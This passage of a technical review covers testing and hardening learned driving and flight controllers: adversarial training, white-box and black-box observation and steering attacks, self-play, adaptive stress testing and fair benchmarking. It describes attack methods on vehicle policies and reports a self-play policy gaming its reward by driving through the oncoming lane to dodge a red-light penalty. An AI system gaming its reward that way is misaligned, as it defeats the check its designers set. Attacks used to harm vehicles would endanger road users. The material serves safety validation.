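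The test is a simulated left turn across traffic, with no signal to stop the other cars. The policy receives 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of six nearby vehicles. It sets an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s², and each episode lasts up to 30 steps.

The adversary may attack in at most five steps per episode. At every step, it receives the true observation, the number of attacks it has left and the action the driver is about to take. It then decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration to provoke. For example, it might wait until the driver is about to brake for an oncoming car and then try to make it accelerate hard instead.

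The software then computes a false observation in 50 small steps, each of which brings the driver's response closer to the adversary's target. Every number in the observation must stay within ε of its true value. The calculation uses the driver's network weights, so this is a white-box attack. The adversary receives a reward only when there is a safety-critical failure, such as a collision.

PPO trains the adversary, but the training update ignores the adversary's chosen acceleration at steps without an attack. The acceleration has no effect at those steps, so the adversary would otherwise learn from outcomes it had not caused.

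The driver learns with SAC, which reuses stored experience. With a budget of five attacks, only a sixth of the steps in a full-length episode involve an attack, so normal driving would dominate the training data in a single buffer. CARRL stores attacked and normal steps in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each. If every episode were full length and used the whole budget, each attacked step would be reused about five times as often as each normal one.

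**The consistency constraint.** On attacked steps, the average KL divergence between the driver's response to the true observation and its response to the false one must not exceed 0.1. The driver's training loss becomes

SAC loss + λ × (average divergence − 0.1)

The weight λ grows while the average divergence is above 0.1 and shrinks towards zero while it is below. The average excludes normal steps, because their divergence is always zero and including them would hide large changes at other steps.

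If a policy's actions follow a normal distribution, a divergence limit of 0.1 allows a false observation to shift the mean action by about 0.45 standard deviations, provided the standard deviation stays the same. The permitted change in acceleration is therefore larger for a policy that acts more randomly. The limit applies to an average, so the policy's response may change much more at an individual step.

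### What CARRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested every resulting policy in 500 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision:

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 13.0 m/s |
| SAC | 10.8 | 56.7 | 87.0 | 90.8 | 12.8 m/s |
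| SAC with a safety constraint | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 12.7 m/s |
| DARRL, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 12.7 m/s |
| CARRL | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 | 11.0 m/s |

PPO's collision-free driving without an adversary revealed little about its resistance to attack. At the smallest limit on the adversary's interference, it crashed in 82 per cent of episodes, while CARRL crashed in 3.7 per cent. CARRL's collision rate rose almost ninefold when the limit increased from 0.05 to 0.07. If the software divides distances by the 200 m sensing range, those limits correspond to errors of 10 m and 14 m.

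The paper's main claim is that CARRL reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66 per cent. That figure is in percentage points, since it is the difference between 61.33 and 38.67 per cent at the largest limit. The relative reduction is 37 per cent at the largest limit and 88 per cent at the smallest.

Part of the improvement may come from driving more slowly, because CARRL's speed without an attack was 15 per cent lower than PPO's. At the maximum deceleration of 7.6 m/s², a car needs about 11 m to stop from 13 m/s and about 8 m from 11 m/s. A comparison with a PPO policy capped at 11 m/s would show how much of the benefit comes from the training method.

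The main test also favours CARRL because it uses the same kind of attack that CARRL faced in training. In another test, Wei and colleagues removed the attack budget, so that the adversary could interfere at every step, and compared CARRL with a variant trained against this continuous attack. CARRL's collision rate was 26.8 per cent lower, but its success rate was also 6.5 per cent lower, which means that the car more often failed to finish the turn in time.

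CARRL kept its lead in both light and dense traffic. In light traffic its success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than the best rival's. In dense traffic it stayed above 50 per cent even at the largest limit. All of these tests ran in the same simulator, at the same type of junction, with other cars that followed a standard driving formula.

### The constrained method of 2025

Fan and colleagues' method, IGCARL, also rewards the adversary for collisions, but lets it interfere at every step. The driver is trained under two constraints. The first limits how much a false observation may change its action. The second requires it to choose low-risk actions when its observations are true, based on the adversary's estimate of how likely each action is to lead to a crash. This second constraint is meant to stop the driver from becoming so used to attacks that it misreads normal traffic.

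The percentage of successful left turns was:

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

IGCARL's advertised gain of 27.9 per cent is relative; the absolute gain is 19 points, from 68.2 to 87.2 per cent. At the smallest limit, it did slightly worse than ordinary SAC. It lost much less speed than CARRL, averaging 12.6 m/s without an attack, compared with 13.1 m/s for the fastest method.

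Both robust methods succeeded more often at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because the larger limit allows every false observation that the smaller one does. Against the same policy, an ideal adversary could therefore do at least as much damage at 0.05. Unless the researchers tested different policies at the two limits, the adversary at 0.05 did not use the strongest possible attack, and 87.2 per cent overstates IGCARL's robustness.

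The study also shows the limits of a consistency penalty. Among the rival methods, a policy trained with TD3, a relative of SAC that chooses actions without randomness, appeared to change its actions least under small observation errors. It still crashed in 76.5 per cent of attacked episodes at the largest attack limit.

Wei and colleagues did not test CARRL against IGCARL, although several people worked on both. The published figures do not show which is better, because CARRL faced at most five attacks per episode, whereas IGCARL could face one at every step. Methods that appear in both studies also scored differently. For example, without any attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5 per cent of episodes in the 2025 study and 18.3 per cent in the 2026 study, at the same traffic density and maximum speed.

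### Defences without adversarial retraining

An engineer can also try to clean the observation before it reaches a trained policy. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) passes the observation through three filters and averages the results. The first adds a little random noise, which may disrupt an adversary's carefully chosen error. The second is a network trained to reproduce normal observations. The third keeps only the main patterns found in normal data.

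| Simulated task | Collision rate without attack | Under attack | With one filter | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3% | 50% | 24–26% | 9% |
| Merging | 1% | 69% | 39% | 2% |

The filters did not fully restore performance on the motorway, where the average reward was 18.4, compared with 30.6 without an attack. The attack was also relatively easy to defend against, because the software calculated each false observation from the policy alone. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation.

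Other researchers train several vehicles together. Fan and colleagues describe a method by Guo and colleagues in which an adversary adds noise to the system's state to lower the vehicles' total reward. This method suits a fleet under one operator better than ordinary traffic, where other cars may not cooperate.

### Self-play: other drivers supply the difficulty

In self-play, a policy trains in traffic where the other road users run copies of the same policy. Each tries to reach its own destination, not to cause crashes, and conflicts arise because their routes cross. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a simulator for this kind of training, the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them.

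Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

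If all the copies behaved alike, the policy would learn to handle only one kind of driver. The simulator therefore gives each road user its own size, responsiveness and reward weights. The penalty for a collision, for example, has a random weight between 0 and 3, so some drivers are careful and others take risks. Each copy receives its own weights as an input but cannot observe anyone else's. This applies domain randomisation to the other drivers as well as to the vehicle.

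The team also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5 per cent occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned only from having to avoid these drivers, not from their experience.

Ordinary driving would also fill most of Gigaflow's training data, so Gigaflow discards the steps where an action's result was very close to PPO's prediction, about 80 per cent of the total. CARRL stores attacked steps in a separate buffer for a similar reason. Both methods make the policy learn more from rare but important steps.

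The finished policy beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, without further training and without any human driving data:

| Benchmark | Test | Gigaflow score | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, three sets of routes | Long routes with staged hazards | 93, 99 and 92 | 90, 94 and 83 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on recorded traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 8-second scenes based on recorded traffic | 99.2 | 94.3 |

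Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the Waymax score themselves because the benchmark has no overall score. They also reviewed the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because the policy's vehicle was already in a collision when the scene began, typically with a pedestrian, or because a simulated car swerved into it.

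### Three million kilometres between incidents

The study reports an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, the team cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States.

This test was much easier than training. Fifty vehicles shared each simulated world, all running the same policy with cautious settings, so the figure measures how safely the policy drives among cautious copies of itself. The team removed the random variation in vehicle dynamics, used ordinary traffic-light timings and let the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. It also made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side, which encouraged the policy to leave more space.

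The Waymax results suggest how much the collision rate depends on the other vehicles on the road. The 44,097 scenes add up to about 98 hours of driving, so five avoidable collisions amount to one every 20 hours. The self-play figure of 17.5 years is about 153,000 hours. The Waymax scenes include merges and turns across traffic, so an average hour of them may well be harder. Even so, a gap of almost 8,000 to 1 is a good reason not to compare the 3 million km with human crash statistics.

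### Driving rules that self-play did not teach

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The policy that did better on most measures trained on only 57 years of simulated driving. On the first set of CARLA routes, it scored 29, while Gigaflow scored 93. Collisions with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar, and most of the difference came from broken traffic rules, wrong turns and vehicles that got stuck.

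To vary how the vehicle responded, the researchers multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made almost no progress.

The policy also exploited a gap in the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a line on the road while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive round the line.

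In another test, copies of the same policy drove two cars towards a junction, one from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided in 63 such scenes, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them. Hiding the line from the policy changed who gave way in only one scene. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake in time.

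Self-play can teach a policy to rely on other drivers to cooperate. In training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one driver with a very low collision penalty, and the other driver's penalty made little difference. On CARLA routes, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake when another car was approaching. Both cars then stopped, and neither made room for the other.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions incompatible with people", so they add a small amount of human driving data to the training. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a related approach, using a large model of human driving to reward the policy for behaving as people do. Both methods bring back some of the human data that self-play was meant to make unnecessary.

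Perception is another obstacle. Gigaflow gives its policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with only simple noise and missing data, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation. *Pictura* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replace those values with simplified camera-like views, which are closer to what a car's sensors supply. Sisask and colleagues assume perfect observation. They consider their collision rates too high for real traffic and say that their policies must first train with hidden objects and detection errors.

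## Searching for failures in a finished controller

After training, engineers still have to find out where the policy fails. They can run it many times in random conditions and count the failures, but a good controller rarely fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. In nearly six million simulated encounters between aircraft, the probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 5,700. At that rate, a tester needs about 570,000 random runs to see 100 failures.

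Failures that need a sequence of events are rarer still. If a crash requires four independent events in a row, each with a 1 in 20 chance, random simulation produces the sequence about once in 160,000 runs. A search can find it in fewer runs because it can detect that the first two events brought the vehicle closer to danger, and then build on them.

Researchers mainly use attacks to look for any failure that interference within a fixed limit can cause, or adaptive stress testing to look for the most probable failure.

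### False observations at a few moments

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, tested how few false observations can make a learned driving policy crash the car. They trained policies with PPO, SAC and TD3 for two simulated tasks, an unprotected left turn like the one in the CARRL study and a merge from a slip road. The adversary could falsify at most four observations in a run of up to 30 steps, changing each scaled number by no more than 0.05. As in CARRL, it chose when to interfere and which acceleration to provoke, and the attack needed the policy's network weights.

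An adversary with only four chances, and a reward only when a collision follows, gets little feedback to learn from. The team therefore collected successful attacks by earlier adversaries and trained a network, called the expert, to imitate them. The new adversary at first stays close to the expert's behaviour, and training loosens that tie as its own results improve. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision:

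| Policy and task | No attack | Adversary trained from scratch | Expert-guided adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2 | 54.7 | 63.7 |
| PPO, merge | 0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| SAC, left turn | 1 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| SAC, merge | 1 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| TD3, left turn | 1 | 39.2 | 80.5 |
| TD3, merge | 0 | 65.5 | 56.0 |

The guided adversary used about three of its four attacks on average. Guidance raised the average collision rate from 64 to 72 per cent, but most of that increase came from the TD3 left turn. On the TD3 merge, guidance weakened the attack.

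The TD3 left turn also shows how much a test's result can depend on luck. Across five trained copies of each adversary, the collision rates of the unguided copies varied by about 23 percentage points around their average, and those of the guided copies by less than one. A tester who trained only one unguided adversary could easily have got a weak one and judged the policy much safer than it was.

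Even the expert missed failures it could have caused. When the team doubled the permitted error in the merging scenario, the expert's collision rate against PPO fell from 16 to 8 per cent. The IGCARL tests also showed that a larger limit could weaken an attack.

Outsiders rarely have the network weights that this attack needs, and *AD$^2$* (2026) criticises earlier attack studies for often assuming that they do. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (Zhang, Azad and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker without the weights can run the policy repeatedly and observe how its output changes. According to *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), repeated queries are too slow to use against a moving car, and attacks prepared on a substitute model weaken when the substitute differs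 from the target.

A manufacturer has the network's weights and should use them to find weaknesses before anyone else does. The resulting collision rate describes how sensitive the network is, but not how likely it is that an outsider could cause the same crash.

### Attacks on the steering

In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (2023), Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared how two kinds of simulated driver cope with altered steering commands on a motorway. One was a modular driver that planned a path and followed it with PID control. The other was an end-to-end driver, a single network trained with SAC to turn camera images into steering and throttle commands. Each had to overtake six slower cars.

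The adversary could add an error only to the steering, so the driver kept full control of the brakes. It had no access to the driver's internal workings or observations and relied on its own camera or motion sensor. It trained against an identical driver in simulation. Its reward favoured side collisions and penalised interference at other times, so it learned to wait until the car was alongside another vehicle before interfering.

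In a follow-up, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, give the steering rule, which they apply ten times a second:

new steering = 0.1 × (driver's adjustment + attack) + 0.9 × previous steering

The driver adjusts the steering by a value between −1 and 1, where 1 is the strongest adjustment to one side. If the driver did not react, a constant attack of 1 would turn the steering from straight ahead to 65 per cent of its maximum within a second. A driver that reacts at once can cancel the attack by steering the other way, but cancelling an attack of 0.5 uses half of the adjustment available in that direction and leaves less for following the road.

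The 2023 comparison put each driver through ten runs at each of 13 attack limits:

| | Modular | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack strength above which most attacks succeeded | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Average time from attack to collision | 1.14 s | 0.87 s |
| Shortest time | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

The team cited 1.25 seconds as the best human reaction time in complex traffic, so a human driver would usually have reacted too late to help. The team concluded that the modular design was more resilient because its PID controller immediately corrects deviations from the path.

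The 2025 study qualifies that conclusion. It adds a feature-fused driver, a network trained with SAC that receives eight numbers instead of images. These include its speed, the direction of the next waypoint and the terms that a PID controller would use. None of the three drivers crashed in 30 runs without an attack. Under attack, they behaved differently:

| Driver | Weak attacks | Strong attacks |
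|---|---|---|
| Modular | Stays precise | Becomes highly vulnerable |
| End-to-end | Follows the path less precisely, as it does without an attack | Copes better than the modular driver |
| Feature-fused | Stays stable | Gets worse sharply above a threshold |

The end-to-end driver copes better only in relative terms. An adversary with a camera and a limit of 1 cut its total reward by 84 per cent, from 346 to 55, and reliably made it hit the first car it met. An adversary with only a motion sensor was somewhat less effective and less consistent. Most of the damage appeared as the limit rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

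A test at one strength could therefore favour either the modular or the end-to-end design, depending on the strength chosen. The comparison also covers only one driver of each kind, and Wu and colleagues had tuned or trained all three for this motorway, so other drivers of the same designs might rank differently.

### Adaptive stress testing

Attack studies limit the size of an error but seldom consider how often it would occur. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learner controls the surroundings, such as the wind, the sensor noise or the other road users, and looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee and colleagues state the goal as

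maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × p(x₃ | s₃) × …, provided that the run ends in a failure

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, x is the disturbance that the learner chooses, and p is the natural probability density of that disturbance. The learner receives these rewards:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step | The logarithm of p(x given s) |
| At the end, if there is a failure | A fixed bonus |
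| At the end, if there is none | Minus the distance by which the vehicles missed each other |

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the learner favors likely disturbances over rare ones. It would select three gusts that each have a 1 in 10 chance, a combined chance of 1 in 1,000, over a single gust with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The learner uses the miss distance to determine which of two harmless runs came closer to a failure.

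*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) applies the same framework to aircraft and to a pedestrian crossing. In each case, the tester has to decide what counts as a failure, what the learner controls and how to score a run.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. ACAS X is not a DRL policy, but the method needs only a simulator and works the same way on a neural network. The prototypes came as compiled software, so the team could not inspect their internal state. The search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator rather than the disturbances themselves, and replaying the same seeds reproduces an encounter exactly. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends more runs on the branches that have earned high rewards.

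An encounter counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 m) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. The search found failures from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. With the same computing time, random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none.

In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. By the time the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above. One type of three-aircraft failure occurred because the systems coordinate in pairs. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the systems instructed all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

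The search could find only failures caused by conditions that the simulator varied. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by a bad radar reading or a pilot who ignored the warning. When the search found no failure, there may have been none, or it may have missed one.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to look for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starting positions and the TCAS failures from 22. Engineers can use the same method to check whether a retrained policy has weaknesses that the old one did not.

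**Cars.** *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) searched for collisions at a pedestrian crossing. The learner controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrians. The car followed a standard driving formula, modified to stop for the nearest pedestrian in the road.

The search found a collision in all three scenarios, but only one collision revealed a fault in the car. In that one, the pedestrian walked almost normally from the kerb into the road, and the car did not react in time because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it.

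Koren and colleagues also compared tree search with DRL as search algorithms. They state that DRL needed less than 1 per cent as many simulator steps as tree search. Their counts support this in two scenarios, but in the third DRL needed 43 per cent as many. The comparison also favours DRL, because the tree search counts are totals for 100 runs. In the third scenario, a single tree search needed about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, while DRL needed 800,000 to converge. However, DRL found a more probable path to the collision in every scenario.

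### Worst cases in flight control

Random tests of flight controllers often draw each disturbance independently, although real disturbances persist. If a simulator picks a push to the left or right at random every second, ten pushes in a row will go the same way only about once in 512 attempts, but a steady crosswind routinely produces such runs. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) instead trains an adversary to generate physically plausible disturbances for a simulated lander. In early experiments, the adversary exposed weaknesses that random disturbances had not.

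*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives figures for a simulated aircraft following a path. The table shows the largest deviation from the path, averaged over the runs:

| Controller | Random disturbances | Adversary's disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 6.5 m | 8.0 m |
| Comparison controller | 9.9 m | 12.1 m |

The adversary increased both deviations by 22 to 23 per cent. Random testing ranked the two controllers correctly but understated how far each could stray. The extra 1.5 m may be harmless in open sky, but it could make the aircraft hit a mast 7 m from the path.

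### From found failures to a failure rate

The share of searches that find a failure is not the controller's failure rate in real use. The ACAS X search steered the aircraft towards each other, so near-collisions in 18 of 100 searches do not mean that 18 per cent of real encounters would end that way.

Importance sampling can produce a failure rate from tests that deliberately make danger more common. The tester has to know how much more common. Let p(x) be the natural probability of the conditions x, and q(x) their probability in the test. In N runs, let Fᵢ be 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated natural crash rate is

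(1/N) × [F₁ × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + F₂ × p(x₂)/q(x₂) + … + F_N × p(x_N)/q(x_N)]

The ratio p/q is the weight of a run. Suppose a dangerous cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, and the test produces it 1 time in 10. Each resulting crash then counts for 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 test runs include 1,000 cut-ins and 50 of those end in a crash, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/10,000, or 5 crashes per million runs. Random testing would need 200,000 runs on average to produce one such crash.

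The estimate depends on accurate natural probabilities. If the cut-in really happens once in 5,000 runs, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The tester also has to guess correctly which conditions lead to crashes. Runs without the cut-in have a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so a single unexpected crash among them would raise the estimate from 5 to 116 per million. If the test happens to produce no such crash, the estimate looks precise but may be far too low. A search such as adaptive stress testing can help identify which conditions to sample more often.

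Long runs cause another difficulty, because the weights of successive steps multiply. If the test makes the event at each of 50 steps twice as likely as it is in nature, the run's weight is about 1 in 10¹⁵. The result then depends on a few runs that happen to have much larger weights than the rest.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by letting the surrounding cars drive naturally except at critical moments, when a reinforcement learner chose dangerous manoeuvres for them. The team removed uncritical states from the learner's training data and joined the critical ones together, so that routine driving did not outweigh the rare events. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. Gigaflow and CARRL later used a similar approach to concentrate the driving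 policy's own training on important steps.

### Which failures are informative

A search with enough freedom almost always finds a failure. Engineers then have to decide whether it calls for a change to the controller.

A failure found by search must be physically possible. Lee and colleagues describe an encounter in which two aircraft start out turning towards each other, but they doubt whether aircraft could ever get into those starting positions. Similarly, an attack must use a false signal that someone could produce. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) dismisses attacks that need direct access to the car's perception software as impractical, and instead studies an object fixed to the ground, which anyone who can reach the road could place.

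Some possible failures are ones that no driver or pilot could avoid. For example, almost no driver could avoid an oncoming car that swerves across the line at the last moment. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only the collisions for which the controlled car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame. Running a second controller in the same situation is a more direct way to check whether a failure was avoidable. When TCAS avoided a collision that ACAS X did not, the collision was avoidable. If both controllers fail, the collision may have been unavoidable, or they may share a weakness.

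The likelihood of a failure matters because fixing it can cause others. In some of the near-collisions, one aircraft suddenly dived or climbed towards the other just before they passed. ACAS X could guard against this by warning earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary warnings on ordinary flights. Lee and colleagues therefore leave the designer to weigh the collision risk against the number of warnings.

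The search scores each path by its probability density, which helps rank paths but is not a probability. One ACAS X failure has a density of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ and another 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The second is far more plausible under the same model, but its density does not mean that it occurs 2.7 times in 10,000 encounters. Natural likelihood is of little use for assessing deliberate attacks, which depend on how much access, equipment and knowledge the attacker needs.

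A network's wrong prediction does not always make the vehicle fail, so tests have to cover the complete system. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested misleading images on three complete driving systems from a public competition. Some images made a network predict the wrong steering or braking, but in some of the systems PID control or a GPS-based rule overruled the prediction.

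The outcome of a test can be milder or more severe on real hardware than in simulation. A real camera may blur a carefully designed pattern until it has no effect, while a delay missing from the simulator may turn a near miss into a crash. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists the transfer of attacks from simulated to real vehicles among the questions that still need study. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran five classes of attack on two types of small, low-cost vehicle, using the same 13-second procedure each time to compare how much each attack changed the vehicle's control. Engineers can check a failure found in simulation in a similar way, by repeating it on the real vehicle at low speed with a soft obstacle and counting how often it recurs.

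## Measuring robustness and comparing controllers

To measure and compare how robust controllers are, testers need to choose the test conditions in advance, use measures that suit the vehicle's job, and do enough runs to tell a real difference from luck.

### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | What it describes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success or collision rate | Share of runs that end well or badly | Near misses |
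| Tracking error | Distance from the intended path | Rare large errors, crashed runs |
| Relative degradation | Loss compared with undisturbed runs | Poor performance to begin with |
| Worst case | The single worst run | How rare that run is |
| Tail average | Average of the worst 5 or 10 per cent of runs | Ordinary performance |
| Energy | Battery use per metre or per completed task | Whether the vehicle did the task well |
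| Control effort | How hard or abruptly the actuators work | Whether the vehicle stayed on its path |

Relative degradation is the easiest of these to misread. Here are invented success rates for two delivery drones:

| | Calm air | Strong wind | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 98% | 84% | 14% |
| Drone B | 70% | 67% | 4% |

Drone B's performance degrades least, but it completes fewer deliveries in both conditions. A reader who saw only the last column would choose the wrong drone.

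Averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one controller is 0.3 m off its path on each of 20 flights, while another is 0.2 m off on 18 flights and 1.2 m off on two. Both average 0.3 m. The average error over the worst tenth of flights, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 0.3 m for the first and 1.2 m for the second. Estimating CVaR reliably takes many runs, because the worst tenth of 20 flights is only two.

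Most studies give tracking error as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. *Leveling the Playing Field* points out that RMSE depends on how long the test lasts. A drone that is 1 m off its path for the first second and 5 cm off after that has an RMSE of 0.45 m over five seconds but 0.15 m over fifty. RMSE is also distorted if the average covers only completed flights, because the worst results of a controller that crashes in the hardest conditions are then left out.

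Controllers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in control effort. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) added up the squared rates of change in a simulated drone's thrust and torques. The total was 1.6 for a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that multiplies errors by fixed gains, and 363 for MPC built on the same model. The tracking error was 0.24 m for LQR and 0.38 m for MPC. Commands as abrupt as those from MPC could overheat a real drone's motors, as an early MonoRace policy did.

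A controller that scores well on one measure can score poorly on another. When Chen and colleagues delayed the commands to a simulated humanoid robot, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of runs.

### Giving the classical controller a fair chance

Learned controllers often enter a comparison with advantages that have nothing to do with learning. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues identify three:

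- Training optimises the policy for a stated objective, while an engineer tunes the classical controller by hand until it seems good enough.
- The policy trains on the manoeuvres in the test, while the engineer tunes the classical controller on a hovering drone.
- The policy receives the next part of the path, while the classical controller receives only the current target.

The team removed these differences in a simulated comparison of PPO and geometric control. The drone, with or without a fixed arm, had to follow smooth looping curves. PPO trained for 200 million steps. An automatic search adjusted the geometric controller's eight gains to maximise the same reward on the same kind of curves, and both controllers received the next ten waypoints. Each then flew 1,000 test runs. These are the results for the drone with the arm:

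| Controller | Position RMSE |
|---|---|
| Learned, with the upcoming path | 0.118 m |
| Geometric, with the upcoming path | 0.136 m |
| Same, but tuned for hovering | 0.153 m |
| Same, but tuned by hand | 0.167 m |
| Geometric, without the upcoming path | 0.318 m |
| Learned, without the upcoming path | 0.406 m |

When both controllers had the same information and tuning, learning cut the error by 13 per cent. Comparing the first row with the fifth gives a reduction of 63 per cent, mostly because only the learned policy in that comparison had the upcoming waypoints. Giving the geometric controller those waypoints reduced its error by 0.18 m, while automatic tuning reduced it by only 0.03 m. Without the waypoints, the learned policy did worse than the geometric controller.

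The learned policy kept a larger advantage on the plain drone, with an error of 0.119 m against 0.158 m for geometric control. It also earned more reward there, 14.2 against 13.4 out of a possible 15. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control earns more reward, but their figures support this only for the drone with the arm, where geometric control scored 13.8 and the learned policy scored 13.6.

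The learned policy recovers faster from a large starting error but settles slightly off target, while the geometric controller's error shrinks to zero. In a simulated ball-catching task with 1.09 seconds to reach each ball, the learned policy caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, the learned policy caught 99 per cent and the geometric controller caught 97 per cent.

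Poor tuning can also reverse the ranking of classical controllers. Dao and colleagues tested four of them in simulated flights through the same 50 combinations of path, payload and disturbance, first with their original settings and then with the best of 12 candidate settings, which they had picked using separate flights.

| Controller | Original RMSE | Tuned RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.300 m | 0.238 m |
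| PID | 0.372 m | 0.226 m |
| MPC | 0.396 m | 0.377 m |
| Sliding-mode control | 1.105 m | 0.115 m |

Sliding-mode control, which pushes the drone back towards a chosen relationship between error and speed, went from last to first. It kept its lead on 50 new combinations, even when every controller had 48 candidates. But the search covered a wider range for one of its gains. When that gain had the same relative range as the others, the controller's error on the new flights was 0.228 m, almost the same as PID's 0.231 m. Controllers with the same number of candidates can therefore still be tuned unequally if their search ranges differ.

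Comparison with an untuned baseline can credit learning with an improvement that came from a setting the learned controller was given. Filatov, Fedorov and Filatova (2026), in *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to choose between five sets of PID gains for a simulated drone. The model succeeded in every run of a 21-scenario test with wind and payloads, while a default PID controller succeeded in 62.9 per cent. One of the five sets was designed for wind. A PID controller that used this set all the time also succeeded in every run, so the 37-point lead came from the gains. It also flew slightly more smoothly than the learned controller at the same speed limit.

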